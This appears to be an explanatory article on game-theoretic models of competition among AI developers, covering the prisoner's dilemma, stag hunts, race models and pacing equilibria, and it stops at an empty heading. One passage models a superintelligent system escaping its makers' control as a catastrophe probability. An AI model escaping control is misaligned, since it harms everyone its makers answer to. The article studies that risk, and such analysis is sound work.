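# Ethical constraints and competitive strategy in AI development

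## The claim that competition punishes ethics, and the games used to test it

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, researchers, investment and computing power. Several have also adopted rules about what they will build and release, such as not training a more capable model until its safeguards are ready. Such a rule is an ethical constraint if the developer follows it even when breaking it would give it a competitive advantage. Many people inside and outside the industry believe that competition punishes these constraints, so that a developer that waits loses to one that does not. This belief matters most for frontier developers, which build the most capable models of their time. Economists, philosophers and political scientists examine it with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

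### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that an ethical constraint loses a developer some time or money. Testing takes weeks, refused customers spend their money elsewhere, and engineers who build safeguards could have been building products. Researchers can check this by comparing the developer's spending and release dates with an estimate of what they would have been without the constraint. The result is seldom in doubt, because a rule that could never lose the developer time or money would hardly count as a constraint.

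A stronger version of the claim is that a constrained developer loses ground to its rivals. Figures from a single company cannot settle this. A month of delay doesn't change a developer's relative position if every rival loses a month too, and a reputation for caution may win back some of the customers that the delay drove away. Testing the claim requires evidence on market shares or capability gaps across several companies, and a way to separate the effect of the constraint from the companies' other differences.

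The strongest version of the claim is that constrained developers disappear or give up their constraints. Testing it requires a long record of the whole industry, showing which companies left, which abandoned a rule, and why. A company can trail its competitors for years while keeping both its rules and a healthy business, or it can drop a rule before losing any ground because its managers fear they will. Studying only today's companies would be misleading, because the sample would leave out any careful firms that failed.

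### Who makes the claim

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down on their own, in a passage reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reported this as an acknowledgement of the risk to a lab of slowing alone, and called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma": AI may be safer if everyone slows together, but whoever slows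 alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

Those two wordings are not equally strong. A company under pressure may still be able to slow down and bear the losses, whereas a company that cannot afford to slow down has no such option. The signatories know the pressure at first hand, but they also work for the competing companies, and describing the pressure as overwhelming gives their employers an excuse for whatever they do next.

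*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists race dynamics among its "risk amplifiers" because racing pushes companies to deploy systems before adequate safety testing.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed expert opinion on a larger scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. One of the study's 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts who rated this risk gave it a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest scores in the study. They estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause a catastrophe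 within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The estimate fell to about 7% assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

Saeri and colleagues explain the danger as a collective action problem in which a developer that slows down to invest in safety puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefits go to society. The panellists' written comments were less uniform. One expected firms to release models even when they privately thought serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies had done. Another thought that a little coordination would help a lot, and suggested that developers could jointly own an insurer that sets minimum standards and polices its members.

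The ratings record how much harm the experts believed racing does to the world, not how much a careful company loses by being careful. The experts rated only risks within their own expertise, and some had nominated themselves. According to the study's limitations section, specialists also often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The fall from 16.6% to 7% suggests that the panel thought racing could be restrained, at least with governments involved, but part of the fall may have occurred because risks with high ratings have more room to fall.

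### The prisoner's dilemma, and where ethics fits into it

A prisoner's dilemma is a precisely defined type of mathematical game. A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Suppose that two developers each choose between Careful development, which waits for safeguards, and Fast development, which does not. They choose once, without knowing each other's choice. Repeated play can change the result. In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first and its rival's second.

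| | Rival: Careful | Rival: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: Careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Developer: Fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival is careful, the developer gets 5 from Fast and 3 from Careful. If the rival is fast, the developer gets 1 from Fast and 0 from Careful. Fast is better either way. The rival reasons the same way, so both go fast and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful.

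That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Mutual care is not an equilibrium, because either developer would gain 2 by switching. The table is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Albert Tucker's name for the game refers to two suspects interrogated separately, each of whom does better by betraying the other.

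The 0 and the 5 in the table represent the lost-ground claim as an assumption, so the table is not evidence for that claim. The game shows that if a lone careful developer does fare that badly, both developers will abandon care, including one that would have been glad to keep it.

This reasoning does not require selfish players. A payoff is the value a player places on an outcome, and a player may value lives, fairness or the welfare of strangers as well as profit. Such values do not always favour caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, distinguish a state that races out of national self-interest from one that races because it thinks its victory would be much better for the world. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) They note that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam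 Altman, have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries reaching AGI first. Two purely altruistic developers can therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if each distrusts what the other would do after winning.

Ethics can enter a strategic problem in three ways, and the first table shows how differently they work.

Ethics can be part of a developer's payoffs. Suppose one developer counts the danger it imposes on other people as a loss of 3 to itself whenever it goes fast. Its payoff from going fast drops from 5 to 2 against a careful rival, and from 1 to −2 against a fast one, so being careful becomes its better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival has no such scruple, it goes fast and gets 5, while the careful developer gets 0. The careful developer loses the race but has not made a mistake by its own standards, since it prefers 0 to −2. However, a large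 enough prize can outweigh this moral loss. If the payoff for going fast alone rose from 5 to 7, the same developer would get 4 after its moral loss, more than the 3 it gets when both are careful, and it would race against a careful rival.

Ethics can instead be a limit on permitted actions. The developer then rules out Fast without weighing the prize, so a larger prize doesn't change its choice. It still gets a payoff of 0 against an unscrupulous rival.

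Ethics can also take the form of a promise to others, which works by changing what the rival expects. In the first table, a promise of care achieves nothing even if the rival believes it, because a rival that is certain of facing a careful developer does best by going fast and getting the payoff of 5.

### A shared disaster turns the dilemma into a stag hunt

The first table leaves out any danger that both developers share. Suppose that if either goes fast, there is a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that would reduce each developer's payoff by 30, an expected loss of 3 each. Subtracting 3 from both payoffs in every cell except mutual care gives a new game.

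| | Rival: Careful | Rival: Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: Careful** | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| **Developer: Fast** | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the rival is careful, a developer now gets 3 from Careful and only 2 from Fast. If the rival is fast, the danger exists whatever the developer does, and Fast (−2) is still better than Careful (−3). Mutual care and mutual speed are therefore both Nash equilibria. This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects, so the result depends on whether they trust each other to cooperate. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. The developers are no kinder than in the first table, but a promise to be careful can now influence a rival, because a rival that believes it will want to be careful too.

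The payoffs also determine how much a developer must trust its rival for Careful to be the better choice. Let *q* be the probability that the developer assigns to its rival choosing Careful. The expected payoff is 3*q* − 3(1 − *q*) for Careful and 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) for Fast, so Careful is better when *q* is above one half. If the expected cost of disaster is 6 instead of 3, *q* only needs to be above one fifth. If the cost is below 2, no amount of trust makes Careful better, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

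The dispute over whether competition punishes ethics is largely about which game the developers are playing. Abraham and colleagues model two countries, exactly one of which will reach AGI first. The first receives *A* and the other *B*. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x*, below one half, of arriving first. Both pay a cost *c* if either accelerates. Before subtracting that cost, a country that accelerates against a patient rival gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when that gain exceeds *c* and a coordination game like the stag hunt when it does not. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the dividing line is a cost of 2.

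*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when building superintelligence alone is worse than mutual restraint. If nobody builds it, everyone gets 0. A lone builder gains *W* if its system does what its makers intend, and loses *D* if the system escapes control, which happens with probability *p*. Building alone is worse once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% for someone who thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, and 50% for someone who thinks the two are equal in size. It therefore depends on the ratio of *D* to *W*, which nobody can measure. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may value winning far more than the argument allows.

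Other writers reach similar conclusions. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly". Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the contest between states as a trust dilemma. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each side.

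Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's verbal argument against racing is stronger than their numerical one. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while its rival races. They lower the payoff of mutual racing to 1 because of its catastrophic risks, and the payoff of racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring the domination that advocates of racing expect. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with those payoffs, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore has to rest on their further argument that a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

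An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues on the opposing side that states will race even when catastrophe is probable, because they regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. The second table can represent that fear if the payoff of a careful developer with a fast rival is lowered from −3 to −10. Careful remains the best reply to Careful, so the game is still a stag hunt, but the probability of a careful rival needed to justify choosing Careful rises from one half to eight ninths. Fear of defeat therefore does not bring the dilemma back, though it may make mutual care almost as hard to reach as it is in the dilemma.

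Other games are also candidates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race in which, in a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each. Game theorists call this Deadlock, a game in which neither side gains from mutual restraint. Private and common interests conflict only over the whole race, as risk builds up. Two safe players can expect 59 in total, while two unsafe players can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so joint safety is better once the risk exceeds about 13%. At the other extreme, a second fast developer may add to the danger. If the shared cost in the second table were 5 when both developers were fast, each would get −4, and Careful would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

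All these games also assume that both sides see the same danger. Suppose that one developer puts the expected loss from disaster at 3 and its rival puts it at 1. The doubter is playing a prisoner's dilemma and goes fast whatever its rival does. The worried developer can predict this, so it goes fast too, since −2 is better than −3. A single doubter therefore removes the cooperative outcome that the stag hunt allows. This is why Abraham and colleagues make cooperation depend on common knowledge of the risks and on verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its promise.

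## Models of a single race: why developers cut safety

In models of a race, developers choose how much safety to give up, and their payoffs depend on who wins and whether a disaster follows. In a two-by-two game, by contrast, developers can only be careful or fast, and the modeler sets the payoff for each outcome directly. Several other race models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which was first a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and then a journal article in 2016.

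### A race in which precautions cost speed

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's system matters. It works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

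A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's system works. Here *e* is the team's enmity, which measures how much it minds losing, from 0 if it does not care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not mean hatred, since a team may mind losing because of the lost profit or because it distrusts what the rival would do with the technology. A promise to share profits, the subject of *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), would lower *e* by giving the losers part of the winner's gains.

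The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by skimping on precautions. When *μ* is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, the slightest cut in safety decides who wins, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

### How much safety a lead can pay for

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its own hastier system works. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. It stops challenging when

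(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to win with as much safety as possible, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead Δ is at least *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20%. In the second case, the runner-up's expected payoff from letting the leader win is half of 0.8, or 0.4. To overtake, it would have to cut its own safety to just below 0.4, which would give it a slightly lower payoff. Halving the enmity cuts the risk by two thirds without any change in either team's skill or fear of disaster.

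The runner-up's precautions matter even though it loses, because they determine how much safety the leader must give up to stay ahead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) derive the runner-up's safety level as (1 − *e*)Δ/*e*, where *e* is enmity and Δ is the leader's lead. This formula applies when the lead is smaller than *e*. In the example, the runner-up's safety level is 0.4 when enmity is 0.5 and zero when enmity is 1.

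The same arithmetic shows when an ethical constraint makes the leader lose the race. With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1, a leader can follow a rule that requires a safety level of 0.4 and still win. If the rule requires 0.5, the runner-up can overtake it with a safety level just under 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to about 90%. A rule can lower the risk if the runner-up follows it instead. If everyone knows that the runner-up will never go below 0.3, the leader can raise its own safety to 0.7 and still win, which cuts the risk to 30%. The runner-up would have lost anyway, but it now has to keep to its rule even though breaking it would let it overtake the slower leader.

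### What the teams know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for the case where no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es* to it, so the expected gain is *esε*/*μ*. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if the team wins. Each of the *n* teams wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose this level, or full safety (*s* = 1) if the formula gives more than 1.

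If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to 1. Strong teams expect to win and can afford precautions, while weak teams gamble. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
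| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest in every row when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would help them. When teams also know where their rivals stand, the race is dangerous if the two best teams are close, because the leader has almost no lead to give up for safety. When each team knows only its own position, the race is dangerous if the winner is weak, which happens only when every team is weak.

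The bottom row is an exception. At low enmity and with a small range of capabilities, teams that know everything about one another run a smaller risk than teams that know only about themselves. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about one another is therefore too sweeping.

Emery-Xu and colleagues narrow the result further. In their model of two states, the better performer is more likely, but not certain, to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main illustration, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two at a decisiveness of 6, where a state with a lead of 0.1 in score has about a 65% chance of winning. Below that level, closely matched states gain too little from cutting corners,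 while states that know they are far apart are still less inclined to do so.

Their historical examples fit this pattern loosely. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States sped up its own satellite programme, whereas South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. Secrecy did not prevent a build-up of long-range missiles. American officials privately believed that they were far behind, and the United States had built 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4. These cases show states speeding up or holding back, but provide little evidence of how much safety they gave up.

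### Whether more developers make the race more dangerous

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually increases the danger. When all capabilities are public, the average lead among *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so the leader has less room to take precautions when there are more teams. With *e* and *μ* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 67% to 83%. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the same change raises the risk from 50% to 80%. A team that cuts safety adds to the danger only if it wins, and with five teams it expects to win only a fifth of the time.

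More teams can make the race safer when each knows only its own capability and the range of capabilities is wide. With an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* at 6, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be a weak one that cuts safety.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first, and safety lowers the chance of "doom" if it does. When more firms split the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

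In a simple model of a race, firms that account for less of the industry's spending on speed gain more by cutting safety. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, which totals 100 units. A firm responsible for half of this spending adds about half a percentage point to its chance by moving one more unit from safety to speed. A firm responsible for a tenth adds about nine tenths of a point, because its rivals account for most of the spending.

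Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in a summary from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. A company's decision to keep racing is therefore weak evidence that its managers think the race is worthwhile.

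In the model, extra resources always bring AGI closer, but when there are few enough firms they can also lower the risk, because each firm spends more on safety as well as on speed. Restricting computing power can then raise the risk. Firms also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the competitive pressure on each of them. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower pace, its rivals slow down too.

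*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three authors, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In its model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, but may cross an unknown threshold that triggers a catastrophe for everyone. Two rivals are the worst case, and each additional rival makes the best equilibrium safer or leaves it unchanged, provided that no player values winning more than it fears catastrophe.

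If the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, the catastrophe risk in Polborn's example depends on how much a stronger technology improves a player's chance of winning. If a player whose technology is 10% stronger than its only rival's has about a 57% chance of winning, the risk is 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. If the same advantage gives a 95% chance of winning, the risk is 42% with two players and 32% with five. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be totally reckless, because a player gains nothing by being careful alone.

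The two conclusions differ partly because the models rest on different assumptions about whose carelessness causes harm. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's precautions, so a team with many rivals can cut safety knowing that it will probably lose and do no damage. In Polborn's model, every player uses its technology, and the least careful one determines the risk for all. A player that is less careful than the rest suffers the full harm of a catastrophe however many rivals it has, but it gains less as their number grows, because a small advantage is less likely to beat a large field. The player that values winning most also determines how much restraint is possible, so one reckless developer can undo the others' caution.

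Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a race between companies. He starts from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which three companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Each company chooses how much computing power to put into capability research, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Speed is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn how to make the systems safe.

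Gan chose the model's settings so that three labs would race at the scenario's speed, which makes the 75% risk an input. The change in risk with the number of labs is more informative. The risk falls to 53% with two labs and rises to 81% with four or five. These figures assume that an extra lab adds no danger in itself. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of danger, a lab's incentive to race peaks at three labs and then weakens, much as in Polborn's model. The total risk still rises for up to five labs, because something can go wrong in more places.

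In all these models, going from one developer to two increases the danger. A third or a tenth developer may or may not increase it further, depending on whether the danger accumulates across developers or comes only from the least careful one, and on whether newcomers bring their own resources or divide existing ones.

### Changing the assumptions

Developers still cut safety in models that allow several companies to succeed, as real markets do, but they cut it less when a lead is worth less. In Gan's model, a lab one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time. If each month of lead mattered half as much, the risk with three labs would fall from 75% to 49%. Removing the link between speed and the prize would cut it to 12%. The remaining pressure comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two thirds falls on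 its rivals. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose jointly. This differs from revealing only who is ahead, because the labs would be sharing the technology itself.

States cut safety further when the loser's dangerous tests also add to the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by letting the overall risk depend partly on the losing state's precautions. If neither state knows its capability and enmity is 1, both choose half as much safety when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's as they do when only the winner's count, unless they were already choosing complete safety. They choose less because each state's precautions slow it down, while its rival shares the benefit.

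*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games, in which each developer decides once and for all. Developers in these games cannot watch their rivals and respond, which removes a possible reason for restraint in a race that continues over time. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait, out of self-interest, to learn from their rivals' experiments. Competition can then make deployment slower than would be best for the firms jointly.

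**The assumption that safety always reduces speed** *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a race to the bottom requires only that spending on safety add less to speed than other spending would, even if it adds something. The size of this difference strongly affects how much safety the leader keeps. If each unit of safety reduced progress by half a unit in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the runner-up would have to cut its safety by twice the lead to overtake. A leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 1 could then choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4. If precautions did not slow progress, the leader would have no reason to cut them.

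However, racing labs offset part of the benefit of better safety research. In Gan's model, making safety work 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But they respond by raising the share of computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the risk falls only to 66%.

In Gan's model, labs gain nothing from serving customers, so with four or five labs in the race they stop serving them altogether. A real company needs revenue to pay for its computing power, which limits how far it can neglect customers. But customers do not necessarily reward care. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Customers discourage developers from cutting safety only if they can tell which ones do it and are willing to leave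 them.

Suppose that they can, and that a runner-up that overtakes the leader by cutting corners loses sales worth 0.2. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety level then rises from Δ/*e* to (Δ + 0.2)/*e*. With a lead (Δ) of 0.4 and an enmity (*e*) of 1, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster falls from 60% to 40%. The race still reduces safety, but the leader now needs a smaller lead to maintain a given level of it.

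**No law.** A fine of 0.2 on the same runner-up would have the same effect as the lost sales. Tan finds in *The Suicide Region* that the prospect of shared ruin does not restrain rivals, but that liability falling on the developer can, if it is above a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. A developer also may not survive a catastrophe to pay for it. A penalty is therefore more likely to change its choice if regulators can impose it for missing precautions before anything has gone wrong.

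## Models of a continuing race: when self-interested rivals hold back

When a race lasts for years, rivals can penalise a developer for cutting corners, just as regulators and customers can. They can watch one another and, if one developer drops its precautions, drop their own in response. A developer that expects this response may keep its precautions out of self-interest.

### The threat of retaliation

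Suppose two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma in the first table of the opening section. Each follows a grim trigger strategy, staying careful until the other goes fast and then going fast forever.

A developer that goes fast first gains 2 in that period, because it gets 5 instead of 3. It then loses 2 in every later period, because it gets 1 instead of 3. How much those losses matter depends on the discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next period. The later losses are worth 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, so staying careful is at least as good as going fast when

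2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2, which simplifies to *δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat is weaker if cheating is hard to detect. If cheating stays hidden for three periods, the cheater gets 5 in each before its rival responds. The condition becomes *δ*³ ≥ 0.5, so the discount factor must be at least about 0.79.

Ordinary impatience is unlikely to stop the threat from deterring cheating. With these payoffs, a company that discounts the future at 15% a year (a yearly discount factor of about 0.87) would have to hide its cheating for about five years to make it worthwhile.

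A race with a decisive finish is a bigger problem, because retaliation comes too late once someone has won. If both developers know which period will be the last, the threat of retaliation fails completely. Nobody can punish them for going fast in that period, so both will. Neither then has a reason to be careful in the period before, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start.

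An uncertain end to the race undermines restraint less than a known one. If the race has a probability *h* of ending after each period, the effective discount factor is *δ*(1 − *h*). With *δ* at 0.9 and immediate detection, the threat of retaliation deters cheating as long as *h* is no more than 44%. If cheating stays hidden for three periods, the limit falls to about 12%. The threat does not deter a developer that expects a secret project to win outright before anyone notices.

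The same mechanism can work against the public. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains how companies can keep prices high without an explicit agreement, because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. For two identical companies, the required discount factor is again 0.5. For *n* companies it is 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. With more companies, each gets a smaller share of the profits from cooperating but could still capture the whole market by undercutting. Restraint would likewise become harder as the number of AI developers grew, if one fast developer could take customers from all the careful ones.

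Ivaldi and colleagues also find that collusion is easier when companies interact often and can see what their competitors do, and harder when the market is innovative. Frontier AI has few competitors but a lot of innovation. Punishment must also be in the punisher's own interest, or nobody will believe the threat. This is harder when the punishment is to race, since racing may expose the punisher to the same disaster as everyone else.

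The time available to respond to cheating can also shrink during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates that if a leading country paused, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up by secretly continuing development. After two years of a mutual pause, the rival would need less than six months, because both countries would have kept adding computing power.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

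*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, combines a continuing race with a shared danger. Two firms each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses, so a year at full speed adds one unit.

A safety threshold represents the capability that safety research and public institutions are ready for. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard rate may jump at the threshold, and it stays level or rises as the more capable firm moves further above it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

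Until then, a firm with capability *A* and a rival with capability *B* earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its profit grows at the rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrinks at the rate *β* when its rival does. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow if they advance together. Firms discount future profits at the rate *r*. A lead brings higher profits, but the race has no finish, so the other firm can always keep developing and may catch up.

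A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm's speed depends on where the firms stand relative to each other and to the threshold. If two firms are level, they race until they reach the threshold, then advance with it at speed *g*. If they start slightly above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, but if they start too far above it, they keep racing. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader, knowing this, chooses the speeds that are best for itself, which may mean slowing immediately, extending its lead first, or never slowing.

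To compare the two strategies, suppose that both firms start level at the threshold. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*) without any risk. The value of all their future profits, as a multiple of the current yearly profit, is

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If they race, their profits grow faster, at the rate *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them. The value is

1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*),

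where *λ* is the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard rate that would make endless racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual hazard, which may rise as the firms move away from the threshold. Joint pacing is worth more than joint racing when *λ* exceeds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

With a discount rate *r* of 0.15 a year, an own-capability effect *α* of 0.20, a rival effect *β* of 0.10 and a safety speed *g* of 0.5, joint pacing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 times current yearly profit. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.05 + *λ*) times current yearly profit, which is less than joint pacing when the effective hazard *λ* exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year.

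### Why a shared preference for pacing may not be enough

That comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together, but not whether one firm could gain by changing its strategy while the other kept its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* answers that second question for strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the safety threshold.

When the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not. Starting from the threshold, a firm can get at least the value of joint racing by racing forever. Its rival cannot go faster than it does, so the danger is the same as in a joint race, and the firm's profits are higher if the rival goes slower. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, each firm has a reason to abandon pacing.

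Above that level, pacing is an equilibrium, but so is racing until the effective hazard exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.10 in the example. Both can be equilibria because a firm loses more by slowing alone than by slowing together with its rival. A leader at the threshold that slows alone from full speed to *g* gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, or 0.10 a year, and escapes the hazard only until its racing rival catches up. When both firms slow, each gives up the same growth but avoids 0.05 a year of damage from its rival's progress, so its net loss is 0.05 a year.

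| Effective hazard in the example | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing only |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.12 | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing, but not racing |

In the middle case, the firms face a problem like the stag hunt. Both would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down if the other will race regardless. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* illustrates this with different numbers. A leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make a self-interested leader race.

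The firms could also use a grim trigger, pacing until one of them departs from the plan and racing forever afterwards. This supports permanent pacing from the same lower cutoff, provided the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*. Above that rate, endless racing may be too dangerous to be a credible punishment. The pacing strategy does not need such a punishment, because the firm that fell behind catches up.

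### What moves the boundaries

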